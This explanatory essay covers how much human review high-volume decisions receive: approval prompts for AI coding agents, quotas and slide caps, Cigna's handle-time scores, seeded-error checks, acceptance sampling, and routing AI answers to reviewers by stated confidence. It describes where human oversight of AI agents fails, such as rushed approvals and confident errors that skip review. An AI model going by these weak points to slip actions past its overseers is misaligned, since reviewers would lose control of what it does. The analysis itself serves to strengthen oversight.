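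Anthropic published the result to support a change to its product, which now uses an automated check in place of most prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Each saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17 to 5 percent compares different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers. Still, real users would have to be several times more careful than the testers for the prompts to catch even half of such commands. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 percent of them. The software developer Simon Willison agreed that constant prompts don't keep people safe, but pointed out that the check still lets 11 percent through.

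### Two hundred prompts a day

None of these publications gives a measured time per prompt, though the software could easily log when each prompt appeared and when the user answered. Anthropic says that prompts can require dozens or hundreds of decisions a day.

| Time per prompt | Total per day |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 17 minutes |
| 30 seconds | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 2 minutes | 6 hours 40 minutes |

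A user can read about 20 words in five seconds, which is enough time to read many commands but not to find out what they would do. Reading an instruction to delete a folder can take two seconds, but checking whether the folder holds the only copy of something may take two minutes.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, or four hours a day over a five-day week. Someone who gets 200 approval prompts in those four hours has 72 seconds for each if she does nothing else. If each prompt takes two minutes to review, the capacity ratio is 1.7. The agent is supposed to save her time, so she will probably spend much closer to five seconds on each prompt. She also loses time whenever a prompt interrupts other work.

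If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, she will see about 50 dangerous commands in a year of 250 working days. At the testers' average catch rate, she would refuse about 7 of them and approve the other 43. At the rate for people who had already seen 50 prompts, she would refuse 2 or 3.

Not every command needs two minutes. If 180 of the 200 are routine and take three seconds each, and she spends two minutes on each of the other 20, the day's approvals take 49 minutes. But she has to recognise those 20 while clicking through the rest, and the testers mostly failed to do that.

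She could also spend her time at other points in the work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers supervise an agent from when they configure it and plan the task through to checking the result. An auditor who times only the final approval would miss that earlier work, some of which may be more useful than the approval. In the *Hedwig* survey, 11 of the 21 experienced users preferred to check in at key milestones. Five eight-minute checks would take 40 minutes a day and give her time to read a plan or run a test. Any command the agent ran between checks would take effect without her approval, so this arrangement is safe only if the agent can't do anything irreversible between them.

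## Setting quotas, caps and quality measures for reviewers

The number of permission prompts a developer answers in a day depends on how fast the agent works. In most other review jobs, a manager or a law sets a minimum output, a maximum output or a time allotment for each type of case. An office can also set none of these.

### A minimum output

The best reason to require a minimum number of decisions from each reviewer is that people are waiting. American veterans can appeal decisions about their disability benefits to the Board of Veterans' Appeals. The board's roughly 90 judges used to decide some 50,000 cases a year, with more than 425,000 pending, according to Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System* (2019). A disputed claim took seven years on average. The department's inspector general estimated that 7 percent of the cases it counted as resolved in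 one quarter of 2016 had ended because the veteran died waiting.

At 50,000 decisions a year, a backlog of 425,000 takes 8.5 years to clear. SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer* reports that the Board raised its output from 52,661 decisions in 2017 to 85,288 in 2018. At the 2018 pace, the same backlog takes five years to clear. But if 90 judges each work 1,700 hours a year, the increase cuts the average judge time per case from about 2 hours 54 minutes to 1 hour 48 minutes. About 100 of the Board's staff attorneys told congressional committees in 2017 that they had lost confidence in its management, partly because a higher production quota and poor training were leading to inaccurate decisions.

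Suppose a benefits reviewer decides six cases a day and gets 5 percent wrong, but gets 10 percent wrong under a quota of eight. The quota raises her correct decisions from 5.7 to 7.2 a day and her wrong ones from 0.3 to 0.8. It therefore does more good than harm unless a wrong decision hurts someone more than three times as much as a prompt, correct one helps. A wrongly refused operation probably does that much harm, but an error on a routine reimbursement may not.

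Wrong decisions also create more work when a court returns them. According to *VA Disability Benefits* (Curda, 2023), testimony to Congress for the auditors at GAO, cases returned by the federal veterans' court made up almost 14 percent of the Board's workload in fiscal 2022. The Board must handle these cases quickly, so other veterans wait longer.

A minimum number of cases works best when the cases are similar and somebody measures errors separately. It is a poor way to set the pace when cases vary, as they do for immigration judges, who are required to complete 700 a year. A low minimum can still help a manager notice that a reviewer has almost stopped working.

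### A maximum output: the 100-slide cap

For decades, American laboratories have worked under a legal cap on how many Pap test slides a screener may read. In a Pap test, a screener examines cells from a woman's cervix under a microscope for signs of cancer or changes that could lead to it. In November 1987 the Wall Street Journal reported on "Pap mills" that gave screeners an incentive to rush. Some laboratories paid by the case or required more than 200 slides a day, according to Paxton (2010), in *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*. A screener who reads 200 slides in eight hours has an average of 2 minutes 24 seconds for each.

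Congress responded with the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988. The federal rules under this law allow a screener at most 100 slides in 24 hours, and fewer if she screens for less than eight hours:

maximum slides = 100 × hours spent screening / 8

Someone who screens for four hours may examine at most 50 slides. That is an average of at least 4.8 minutes per slide, so the formula limits speed as well as volume. One inspector, Robert Bredt, told Paxton that a laboratory with a single slide a year could break the rule by finishing it in four minutes. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) also requires screeners to record their slides and hours, including work for other laboratories. Otherwise someone could examine 100 slides for one employer in the morning and 100 for another in the evening.

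If a screener exceeds her limit, the laboratory has to re-examine every slide she screened that day. Bredt had never seen a laboratory discover such a breach itself. The usual forms showed whether someone had passed 100 slides, but not whether she had worked too fast for the hours recorded. An office that sets a cap should have its software calculate the hourly rate, since few people will do it by hand every day.

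Computer-assisted screening made slides harder to count. From 2003, devices could pick out the parts of a slide that looked unusual, and the screener examined the whole slide only if she saw something abnormal in those parts. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed up to 200 slides a day with the first device and 170 with another. Inspectors disagreed about how to count slides that needed both steps until the FDA clarified this in 2010. A slide now counts as half if the screener looks only at the selected parts, and as one and a half if she then examines all of it.

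If a share m of slides needs a full examination, the average slide counts as 0.5 + m, and the daily maximum is 100 / (0.5 + m) slides.

| Slides needing full examination | Most slides in eight hours | Average time per slide |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 2:24 |
| 10% | 166 | 2:53 |
| 20% | 142 | 3:22 |
| 50% | 100 | 4:48 |

(Times are in minutes and seconds.)

A screener who examines 160 slides with the first device, 40 of them in full, is below the device's limit of 200, but her count under the newer method is 120 × 0.5 + 40 × 1.5 = 120, which exceeds the limit of 100. The newer method gives her more time when more slides look suspicious, as a workload rule should. Some in the field object that it penalises a screener for finding abnormalities, because she already has an impression of the slide when she starts the full examination. A screener who is near her limit and still has slides waiting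 also has a reason to decide that a doubtful slide doesn't need a full examination. A laboratory can check for this by comparing how often she orders full examinations early and late in the day.

The evidence for the limit of 100 is weak. Ann Moriarty, who chaired the College of American Pathologists' cytopathology committee, told Paxton that nobody had a scientific basis for it. She said recent studies had found that screeners miss more abnormalities as volume rises. She argued that a laboratory that wants the catch rate it gets at 40 slides a day should set its limit at 40. The American Society of Cytopathology later recommended an average of fewer than 70 slides a day with computer-assisted screening. California has a cap of 80. The New York state laboratory's proposed standards (Wadsworth Center, 2026) would also limit screeners to 80 gynecologic slides in at least eight hours, or six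 minutes each.

Others want limits that leave more room for new technology. In comments to a federal advisory committee, Roberson (2012) pointed out that the 100-slide limit predates automated screening. Some laboratory directors also believe that good screeners do better at higher volumes because they get into a rhythm. Both claims can be tested, and a screener's own sense of rhythm can't replace the test. If she catches as many known abnormalities at 120 slides as at 80, a cap of 80 only makes patients wait.

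Managers can also turn a maximum into a target. Federal rules require laboratories to set a limit for each screener based on her performance and reconsider it every six months, and forbid them to use the legal maximum as a performance target. Bredt nevertheless estimated that 95 to 99 percent of screeners had the legal maximum as their personal limit. Moriarty described rumours of employers telling people to finish 200 computer-assisted slides before going home, though she knew of nobody who did this. Long hours would keep the hourly rate legal but leave the screener tired by the end of the day.

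Moriarty credits workload limits with much of the improvement in screening since 1988 and thinks they have done more good than the tests screeners must take. This is an informed opinion, but laboratories also began rechecking slides and reviewing patients' earlier results, so nobody can tell how much the limits contributed. Their clearest benefit is that they rule out the worst workloads even when an employer has no interest in measuring errors.

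### A time allotment for each type of case

A manager can instead give each type of case its own time limit, as the patent office does. This is fairer to reviewers with difficult cases, but how well it works depends on how the manager sets the limits and what happens to reviewers who exceed them.

Cigna's system for its medical directors shows both problems. Besides signing PxDx denials, these doctors decide requests for approval before treatment, known as *prior authorisation*. Nurses can approve payment themselves, so the doctors mostly receive cases that nurses have marked for denial or are unsure about. A monthly dashboard let more than 70 of the doctors compare their output, according to Rucker and Armstrong's (2024) investigation for ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her to Review Patients’ Cases Too Quickly*. In early 2022 the dashboard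 listed a "handle time" of four minutes for a prior authorisation, four and a half for a hospital discharge decision, and two to five for most drug requests.

Cigna would not say how it calculated the score beside each doctor's name. The reporters found that one formula exactly reproduced the scores of 87 percent of the doctors and came within one or two percentage points for all but one of the others:

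score = total handle time for the cases decided / hours worked

A doctor who spends 140 hours solely on prior authorisations must decide 1,470 of them to score 70 percent, which leaves an average of 5.7 minutes for each. To score 100 percent, she has an average of four minutes for each.

Debby Day had worked for Cigna for nearly 15 years when her managers put her on a performance plan in October 2020. They told her to raise her score to at least 70 percent, slightly below the median, or risk losing her job. Day said she was slow because she read the patients' records and kept finding mistakes in the nurses' work. One nurse had entered a mother's name instead of her newborn's on a request for an epilepsy evaluation. Another had recommended refusing an ultrasound of the neck when the injury was to the hip. Catching these mistakes took time but added nothing to her score. Day said that when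 she asked how often patients overturned the doctors' decisions on appeal, nobody would tell her.

Cigna called Day a disgruntled former employee and said the reporters' copy of the dashboard was inaccurate, without explaining how. The company said it used the dashboard mainly to plan staffing and did not tie doctors' pay to denials or handle time. But Day's manager had written in a 2019 email that transaction volume was one factor in raises, bonuses and stock awards. Cigna also acknowledged that managers might discuss the figure with a doctor whose results were unusual. The emails and the performance plan are good evidence that speed mattered to Day's managers. They don't show how many more wrong decisions the faster doctors made, which only Cigna could have measured.

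Day and Cigna also disagree about what handle time means. Cigna said it was the average time its doctors took, while Day and others understood it as the most time they should take. Both could be right, in which case times can fall without anyone deciding to cut them. If three doctors take two, four and six minutes, their average is four. If a manager then makes the slowest one finish in four, the new average is 3 minutes 20 seconds. If the allotment is reset to that average, even the doctor who always took four minutes will look slow. An allotment should come from a timed trial, not from last year's average.

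The two sides also dispute which decision is quicker. Day described the pressure as "Deny, deny, deny", because a doctor could paste in the nurse's wording and close the case. Another former medical director agreed. Cigna replied that approving everything would be far quicker, since a denial can require further review, a letter and a call to the patient's doctor. Which is quicker probably depends on how much of that work the nurse had already done. Cigna could settle the dispute by publishing the median time for approvals and denials of the same type of case.

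### Why the countable part crowds out the rest

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, two economists, explained why rewarding output can harm quality even when the employer can count output perfectly. In Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, a worker divides her attention between several tasks. Applied to a reviewer, t₁ is the attention she gives to being right and t₂ the attention she gives to finishing cases. Her effort has a personal cost C(t₁ + t₂), which depends only on the total. Her pay is

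w = αx + β

where x is the number of cases she finishes, α is the bonus per case and β is her salary. A minute of effort costs her the same wherever she spends it, so she spends it where it earns more. Nobody can measure t₁, so it earns nothing. Any positive bonus for cases therefore leads her to put all her attention into finishing them.

Without a bonus, a reviewer still works up to the point where more work becomes unpleasant, and she is willing to divide her attention as the office asks. If cases decided without any attention to accuracy are worthless to the office, the best bonus is zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for a building contractor whose punctuality is easy to measure but whose attention to detail is not. The result holds even if the contractor doesn't mind uncertain pay.

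Paying for quality as well solves the problem only if the office can measure quality precisely. When tasks don't compete for attention, the model gives the best reward for task i as

αᵢ = Bᵢ / (1 + r Cᵢᵢ σᵢ²)

Here Bᵢ is the value to the office of a little more effort on the task, r is how much the worker dislikes risk, Cᵢᵢ is how quickly more effort becomes harder, and σᵢ² is the noise in the measure. The noisier the measure, the weaker the reward should be. When tasks do compete, an office that rewards quality weakly should also reward quantity weakly. An office that plants only ten errors per reviewer has a very noisy measure of quality, so it should pay a salary and leave both quality and quantity out of any bonus.

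Rewarding output is less harmful if the two tasks help each other, for example if careful reading makes a reviewer faster on later cases. The model's extreme prediction also assumes that the reviewer doesn't care how she divides her attention. Day did care, and kept reading closely when her managers threatened to fire her. But a quota can lower quality even if no reviewer changes her habits, because careful reviewers are more likely to leave or be dismissed.

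The model also implies that it is better to give easily measured tasks to one worker and the others to someone else. At a claims office, a clerk could check that each file is complete and earn a bonus for volume, while a salaried doctor decides whether the treatment is necessary.

The model gives good reason to set no numerical target for individual reviewers, but it leaves out the people waiting. Without a target, a reviewer can spend a week on one file while nobody notices the queue growing. Reviewers may also infer a target from a ranking or a manager's remarks. An office can avoid much of this by using time allotments to decide how many reviewers to hire and keeping names out of the calculation. Cigna says its dashboard was mainly for such staffing decisions. A cap on each person's hourly pace further protects reviewers who face strong pressure from a client or an owner.

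### An accuracy score that misled

Many offices publish an accuracy score to show that higher output has not made decisions worse. The Board of Veterans' Appeals reported accuracy of 91 to 95 percent for over a decade, including 94 percent for 2018, when its output rose by 62 percent. To produce the score, experienced attorneys read a random sample of draft decisions and sent the judge a memo if they found a legal error. The judge could then correct the draft before the Board issued it.

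In *Quality review of mass adjudication* (2019), Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues used the random selection to test whether the review worked. They examined nearly 600,000 cases from 2002 to 2016, when attorneys reviewed 5 to 10 percent of drafts. If the attorneys were catching the errors that mattered, veterans should have appealed the reviewed decisions less often, or the court should have sent fewer of them back. They found no appreciable effect on either.

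This comparison could miss a deterrent effect, because every judge knew that the attorneys might read any draft. The programme could have made judges more careful in all their cases, and reviewed and unreviewed decisions would still have looked alike. But the court returned nearly three quarters of the decisions that the attorneys had called error-free and veterans then appealed, so any deterrent effect still left a great many faults.

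The Board got a high score largely by defining errors narrowly. Under the rules Curda describes, the attorneys looked only for "undebatable" mistakes, and an error counted only if most of the attorneys and their chief agreed on it. In fiscal 2022 they found errors in 144 of 1,779 drafts under the newer appeals system, an accuracy rate of 91.9 percent. Meanwhile, the court was returning about 80 percent of the Board's decisions that veterans appealed, mostly because the Board had not explained its findings adequately.

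If the attorneys flagged appealed cases as often as other cases, they flagged at most about one in ten of the appealed cases that the court would return (8.1 / 80). Appealed cases are not typical, so the 80 percent isn't an error rate for the whole Board. Board officials said that the court had broad discretion over what counts as an adequate explanation, and that many returns came from mediation, without a judge examining the case. Still, the attorneys clearly applied a very different standard from the court's, which was the one veterans depended on.

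The sample was large enough to estimate the score within 1.5 percentage points over a year, but the score's definition was still flawed. The Board also didn't track whether judges fixed the errors in the memos. One official calculated the score and nobody checked the work. The Board had lost the original data for two of the four years the auditors examined.

Every error the attorneys recorded lowered a figure that the Board reported to Congress. Ho and colleagues conclude from internal records that this put measuring accuracy in conflict with correcting errors. Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues argue in *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* that the programme mainly gave Congress an appearance of accuracy. David Ames had run the review office, so this is partly an insider's judgment, but the lack of any effect in the randomised comparison doesn't depend on his word. Somebody whose budget and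 pay don't depend on the score should keep the data, define an error in advance and calculate the result. Such a check would have ruled out the patent office's scores, which divided errors from a few reviewed decisions by all the decisions an examiner had issued.

### Measures for a review desk

The most useful figure is the catch rate on seeded errors, alongside the false override rate. Reviewers can game it by learning to recognise the planted files, for instance by their numbers, or by warning each other. Managers can game it by planting only obvious mistakes. Screeners' proficiency tests have a similar weakness even when nobody cheats. Nearly all experts must agree on a slide for it to make a good test, so the test is a poor measure of how screeners handle the doubtful slides they see on an ordinary day. Moriarty thinks people have mostly become better at taking the test.

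If reviewers are warning each other, the first person to see a planted error will miss it more often than those who see it later. If they have learned to recognize a pattern in the planted errors, the catch rate will fall when someone outside the desk plants a new kind. The office can also compare the time reviewers spend on planted errors with the time they spend on real errors they catch. Comparing it with the time spent on all other files would be unfair, because writing up an error takes time.

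A random sample of finished cases shows how reviewers handle the machine's own mistakes. Software should draw the sample after the verdict, so that neither the reviewer nor her supervisor can prepare for it. A supervisor can still spoil the sample by replacing awkward files or reporting them missing, but comparing its mix of cases with the queue's can reveal this. If 30 percent of the queue is long files, a random sample of 50 should contain about 15, and the chance of getting five or fewer is less than one in a thousand.

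An office may also want to recheck its riskiest cases. New York's proposed standards for Pap tests (Wadsworth Center, 2016) called for laboratories to re-examine at least 10 percent of negative slides, including some from patients at higher risk. The rechecks counted towards the workload limit of whoever did them. Results for high-risk cases need to be reported separately from those for a random sample. If 50 random files contain one error and 50 high-risk files contain six, the combined rate is 7 percent, but the best estimate for the whole queue is the random sample's 2 percent. A manager could also improve the combined score simply by choosing fewer high-risk files.

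Approving and rejecting should take about the same effort once the reviewer has made up her mind. The office can ask for one sentence of reasons either way, offer prepared wording for both verdicts or neither, and leave the time spent writing letters out of the productivity figures. Reviewers can avoid giving a real reason by pasting the same sentence into every file, but identical sentences are easy to find, as are reasons entered within a second of opening the case. If each reason has to mention a fact from the file, a second reader can check whether the fact is there.

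Managers don't need to set a target for the override rate, high or low. If they expect reviewers to reject 5 percent of cases, a reviewer who has rejected too few can reject more over harmless faults in the last week of the month, and one who has rejected too many can let real errors through. Managers can spot the late rejections by checking their dates and find the missed errors through a blind second reading.

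Reviewers may also follow a target that nobody has written down, and their rates will then be too similar. Suppose ten reviewers each get 400 randomly assigned cases and would reject 5 percent in the long run. Chance alone gives their rates a standard deviation of

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 400) = 1.1 percentage points

so the highest and lowest would usually be about three points apart. If all ten fall between 4.9 and 5.1 percent, they are almost certainly steering towards a number. Someone should ask them where they got it.

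## Deciding what to review when there is not time for everything

Caps and time allotments don't give reviewers more hours. When a desk's capacity ratio is far above 1, most of its cases will go unexamined, and the manager can either choose which ones or leave that choice to the individual reviewers.

### One hundred hours and 300,000 cases

Take the budget behind Cigna's PxDx figure, 100 reviewer hours for 300,000 cases. If reviewers spread their time evenly, each case gets 1.2 seconds. If a full review takes five minutes, the capacity ratio is 250. Suppose 5 percent of the cases, or 15,000, are wrong.

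The table compares four ways to spend the hours. It assumes that a reviewer with 1.2 seconds confirms whatever the machine proposed. For longer reviews, it uses the invented accuracy curve from earlier, in which reviewers catch 44 percent of errors at 80 seconds and 82 percent at five minutes. In the last row, software has picked out a group of cases, 40 percent of which are wrong.

| Use of the 100 hours | Cases reviewed | Errors among them | Errors caught | Errors left in all 300,000 |
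|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every case, 1.2 seconds | 300,000 | 15,000 | 0 | 15,000 |
| Random cases, 80 seconds | 4,500 | 225 | 99 | 14,901 |
| Random cases, 5 minutes | 1,200 | 60 | 49 | 14,951 |
| Riskiest cases, 5 minutes | 1,200 | 480 | 394 | 14,606 |

None of these choices helps many of the people affected. Even if all 1,200 fully reviewed cases were wrong and reviewers caught every one, 92 percent of the errors would remain. At this ratio, reviews are useful mainly for what the office learns from them.

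A random sample of 1,200 measures a 5 percent error rate to within about 1.2 percentage points, so the office would know that roughly 11,000 to 19,000 of its decisions were wrong. The reviewers would also see what kinds of errors occurred. If half came from one diagnosis code missing from the software's list, adding the code would prevent about 7,500 errors in the next 300,000 cases, 19 times as many as reviewers catch in the best row of the table.

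The margin of 1.2 points assumes that reviewers judge every sampled case correctly. If they catch 82 percent of errors and wrongly reject 2 percent of correct cases, they will reject 6 percent of the sample. The office can correct for this if it has measured both rates:

error rate = (rejection rate − false override rate) / (catch rate − false override rate) = (0.06 − 0.02) / (0.82 − 0.02) = 5%

The correction widens the margin to about 1.7 points, or more if the two rates are uncertain. Reviews of 80 seconds catch twice as many errors in the same hours, but reviewers then approve more than half of the wrong cases they open. A small mistake in the measured catch rate also distorts the estimate more.

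A random sample is also a poor way to find rare but dangerous errors. If one case in 10,000 contains a particular error, it affects 30 people, but a sample of 1,200 has only an 11 percent chance of including any of them. An office that knows what such an error looks like should search for it directly.

### Letting a sample decide for a batch

Manufacturers have long inspected a sample of goods to decide what to do with the rest, a method known as *acceptance sampling*. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, in the statistics handbook of NIST, the American standards institute, gives the example of bullets in the Second World War. Testing a bullet destroys it, so an army that tested every bullet would have none left. Dodge and Romig set out the method in *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (1929) and later published tables for inspecting products used in the Bell telephone system.

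The inspector takes a random sample of n pieces from a batch. If she finds no more than c defective pieces, where c is the *acceptance number*, she accepts the whole batch. If she finds more, someone inspects every remaining piece and replaces the defective ones.

Dodge and Romig (1941), in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, work through a batch of 1,000 pieces. The buyer wants at most a 10 percent chance of accepting a batch in which 3 percent of the pieces are defective. Several combinations of sample size (n) and number of defective pieces allowed in the sample (c) meet that condition, so the buyer picks the one that requires the least inspection at the factory's normal defect rate of 0.45 percent.

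| Sample size | Acceptance number | Chance that a normal batch fails | Average pieces inspected per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0 | 28.7% | 340 |
| 125 | 1 | 10.9% | 220 |
| 170 | 2 | 4.2% | 205 |
| 250 | 4 | 0.6% | 255 |

The best plan is to inspect 170 pieces and accept the batch if no more than two are defective. About one normal batch in 24 fails, and inspecting its other 830 pieces raises the average number inspected per batch by 35. Because inspectors remove the defects from every failed batch, the long-run average share of defective pieces among those that get through is at most about 0.7 percent under this plan, however bad the incoming goods are.

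These figures assume that inspectors catch every defect. If they catch only 80 percent, the chance of accepting the 3 percent batch doubles to about 21 percent, and the sample must grow to about 212 to restore the original protection. False rejections have a larger effect. If the same inspectors also reject 1 percent of good pieces, about 40 percent of normal batches fail instead of 4 percent. An office using this method should therefore have a second person confirm each error before it counts against the batch.

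The plan would take 51,000 reviews, or 4,250 hours, if the 300,000 cases were split into batches of 1,000. But the sample size hardly depends on batch size, so six batches of 50,000 would need only about 177 reviews each, and all of them would fit within 100 hours. The cases in a batch should be similar, though, and Dodge and Romig warn against combining goods made under different conditions. A batch that mixes vitamin tests with cancer scans could pass because the vitamin tests were fine.

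Handling a failed batch is harder, since reviewing the rest of the 50,000 decisions would take more than 4,000 hours. An office that doesn't have that much time has to set another consequence in advance, such as holding the decisions or returning them to the team that runs the software. In Dodge and Romig's experience, the prospect of full inspection pushed manufacturers to control quality during production. Software that gets 5 percent of cases wrong would pass this test less than once in 100 batches, so the office would have to fix it or stop using it.

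### How much full inspection catches

Sampling loses less than it may seem to, because inspecting everything would still miss some defects. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* puts the usual error rate of human inspectors at 20 to 30 percent, citing research from 1975. The rate falls to about one error in 1,000 only on very simple accept-or-reject tasks. Inspectors miss defects much more often than they reject good items, though giving them too much time can also lead to false alarms.

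Inspectors still make many errors when the stakes are high. For *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts*, Judi See of Sandia National Laboratories had 82 inspectors check 140 nuclear weapons parts for eight kinds of defect. They rejected 85 percent of the defective parts, not much better than the industry average of 80 percent, but they also rejected 35 percent of the good ones. At those rates, inspectors checking a batch of 1,000 parts with 50 defective would reject about 42 bad parts and 332 good ones.

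People reviewing claims may catch errors at a higher or lower rate than people inspecting parts for scratches. But if reviewers caught 80 percent of the errors in the 300,000 cases, spending five minutes on every case would take 25,000 hours and still leave 3,000 errors. Reviewing every case protects individuals far better than reviewing a sample, but an office that does so should keep measuring what share of errors its reviewers catch.

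### Sending doubtful cases to a person

Routing means using a score to decide which cases a person sees. The score may reflect how much harm a mistake would do, estimated for example from the cost of the treatment, or how uncertain the machine is about its answer. Combining the two is best, because an uncertain decision about a $20 test may matter less than a fairly confident one about surgery.

If the machine decides a share s of the cases alone and gets a share a of those right, and reviewers get a share h of the others right, the overall accuracy is

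R = s × a + (1 − s) × h

Routing helps when the machine is more accurate on the cases it keeps than on the ones it passes on. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study by the AI company Scale AI, measured how much it helps. The researchers gave 16 AI systems 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether an intensive-care patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system answered and stated its confidence as a percentage. The researchers used half the cases to choose a confidence threshold below which a clinician would review the answer, and tested that threshold on the other half.

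On their own, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8 and 72.5 percent. To qualify at a target of 76 percent, GPT-5.4 needed a person to review 39.2 percent of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6 percent, because Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Picking cases at random would have required reviewing about 48 percent for either system, so routing by confidence reduced review by roughly 19 percentage points for Sonnet 5 and 9 for GPT-5.4.

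The gap between GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 is less certain than it looks. The systems give their confidence in coarse steps, so a threshold often overshoots the target. Two other systems with equal accuracy needed review rates of 61.9 and 33.9 percent, even though the first had the better confidence signal. When Chatrath and colleagues also counted serious faults in how a system reached its answer, the figures for GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were closer, at 46.9 and 41.6 percent.

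No clinician reviewed the routed cases. The study assumes that reviewers get 90 percent of them right, and the results depend heavily on this.

| Assumed reviewer accuracy | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Systems that must send every case to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 39.2% | 29.6% | 1 of 16 |
| 80% | 68.8% | 41.6% | 9 of 16 |

The routed cases are the ones that were hard for the machine, so they may well be hard for people too. If reviewers become less accurate because they are short of time, more cases have to go to them to reach the same target, and each case then gets even less time. Routing also saves little when the target is high. With reviewers at 90 percent, every system had to send more than 90 percent of cases to a person to meet a target of 85 percent.

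The main weakness of routing by confidence is that reviewers never see confident errors. In the half of cases where each system was most confident, 16 to 26 percent of its answers were wrong. Google's Gemini models reported 100 percent confidence in up to 73 percent of cases, and a threshold cannot distinguish among those cases. At the thresholds in the main comparison, wrong answers bypassed review in about 11 of every 100 cases with Sonnet 5 and about 13 with GPT-5.4.

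The office therefore needs a random sample of the cases that the routing rule lets through. Of its 1,200 reviews, it could give 900 to the riskiest cases and 300 to this sample. If 40 percent of the riskiest 900 are still wrong, reviewers would catch about 307 errors instead of 394, but the office would learn the error rate among the unrouted cases to within about 2.5 percentage points. Reviewers should get both kinds of case in one queue without knowing which is which, because they might otherwise hurry through the random ones.

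### The person whose case was skipped

Reviewing a sample controls the average error rate, but it doesn't help someone whose case was decided wrongly and fell outside the sample. Dodge and Romig acknowledge that a buyer who samples can't make sure of each piece, and they say that sampling may not be suitable for characteristics of vital importance. A buyer of lamps can accept a few bad ones, but a patient wrongly refused an operation gains nothing from an office's low average error rate. With 1,200 random reviews among 300,000 cases, there was a 0.4 percent chance that a reviewer would look at her case.

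I think this objection is decisive wherever people are entitled to individual review, whether by law or because the organisation promised it. Reviewing only a sample, or only the cases a risk score marks as unusual, doesn't give everyone the review they are owed. But the objection applies equally to spreading the hours evenly, because 1.2 seconds per person is enough time to sign each of the 300,000 decisions but not to review any of them. An office that owes each person five minutes has to find 25,000 hours or make fewer decisions.

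Where there is no such entitlement, sampling can still protect people outside the sample if it happens before the decisions take effect. When a batch fails the sample check and the office holds it, everyone in the batch benefits. If the sample is used only for a quarterly report, it can help future applicants at best.

### Fewer cases, more reviewers or no reviewer

Slowing the intake works when the capacity ratio is only a little above 1. To give every case it accepts a full review, the office must turn away or postpone a fraction of cases equal to 1 − 1/ratio, which is 29 percent at a ratio of 1.4 and 99.6 percent at a ratio of 250. The harm from slowing down also depends on who is waiting. A company can tell its coding agent to produce fewer changes without depriving anybody of a benefit, but an insurer that stops accepting claims only shifts the harm to the people it turns away.

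Adding staff preserves individual review, and it is easier to justify when errors are expensive. If a doctor costs $150 an hour, a five-minute review costs $12.50. If 5 percent of decisions are wrong and reviewers catch 82 percent of those errors, each review prevents an average loss of $8.20 when an error costs the patient $200, and $820 when it costs $20,000. On money alone, hiring is justified for the $20,000 errors but not the $200 ones. If the 300,000 cases arrive every two months, reviewing all of them would take about 88 doctors working 1,700 hours a year each.

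The third option is to declare a class of decisions automatic, tell people so, and let them appeal to a person. This removes a meaningless signature and frees the reviewers' hours, but handling appeals properly takes a lot of time. Suppose 15,000 people appeal, 3,000 of them with good reason, and each appeal takes 20 minutes, for a total of 5,000 hours. If reviewers recognise 80 percent of the justified appeals, they correct 2,400 errors, six times as many as they could with the best use of the original 100 hours. Another 12,600 people still have a wrong decision.

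An appeal works only if the person learns of the decision, understands the reason and can wait for the outcome. The reviewer must also look at the evidence afresh, which the first Cigna doctor to hear Nick van Terheyden's appeal evidently didn't do well enough. The office should continue to sample decisions that nobody appeals, because some errors have no likely appellant. The owner of an invalid patent, for example, is happy to keep it. An appeal also comes too late after a military strike or the deletion of a database.

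### A procedure for choosing

The office should first divide its cases into classes with similar stakes and work out the capacity ratio for each. A single ratio for the whole office can hide a small class of high-stakes decisions that it could easily review in full. If a class has a ratio comfortably below 1, reviewers can examine every case, and the office can test how well they do so by seeding errors.

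If the ratio is above 1, the office should check whether anyone in the class is entitled to individual review. Those cases get the full time, and the office has to add reviewers or reduce volume until it can provide that time. For the others, the choice depends on how much harm a wrong decision does and whether anyone can undo it. The table's dividing line of 2 is a judgment based on how hard it is to turn away more than half of the intake.

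| A wrong decision is | Capacity ratio from 1 to 2 | Capacity ratio above 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Grave and permanent | Slow the intake or add reviewers until every case gets a full review | Carry out only the decisions that people have fully reviewed |
| Grave but reversible | Add reviewers, and start with the riskiest cases | Review the riskiest cases first, sample the rest, and suspend decisions during an appeal |
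| Minor but permanent | Sample each batch before it takes effect | Do the same, and return failed batches to whoever runs the machine |
| Minor and reversible | Review the riskiest cases and a random sample, and offer an appeal | Declare the decisions automatic, keep the random sample, and staff the appeal |

Most of the 300,000 claims would belong in the bottom right of the table if they are for tests that cost a few hundred dollars and have already been done, and if the insurer can still pay later. A $350 bill may not be minor for a poor patient, so the insurer shouldn't decide alone which bills are minor. It could spend 50 of its 100 hours on 600 random cases, which would measure a 5 percent error rate to within about 1.7 points if the reviewers judge them correctly. The other 50 hours could go to the riskiest cases, and appeals would need a separate budget.

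The insurer should also decide beforehand what error rate is too high. If the limit is 3 percent and the sample shows 5, the software should stop refusing claims of that type until someone has found the cause. Without such a limit, a manager who sees 5 percent can decide that it is tolerable.

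## What the law asks of a fast review

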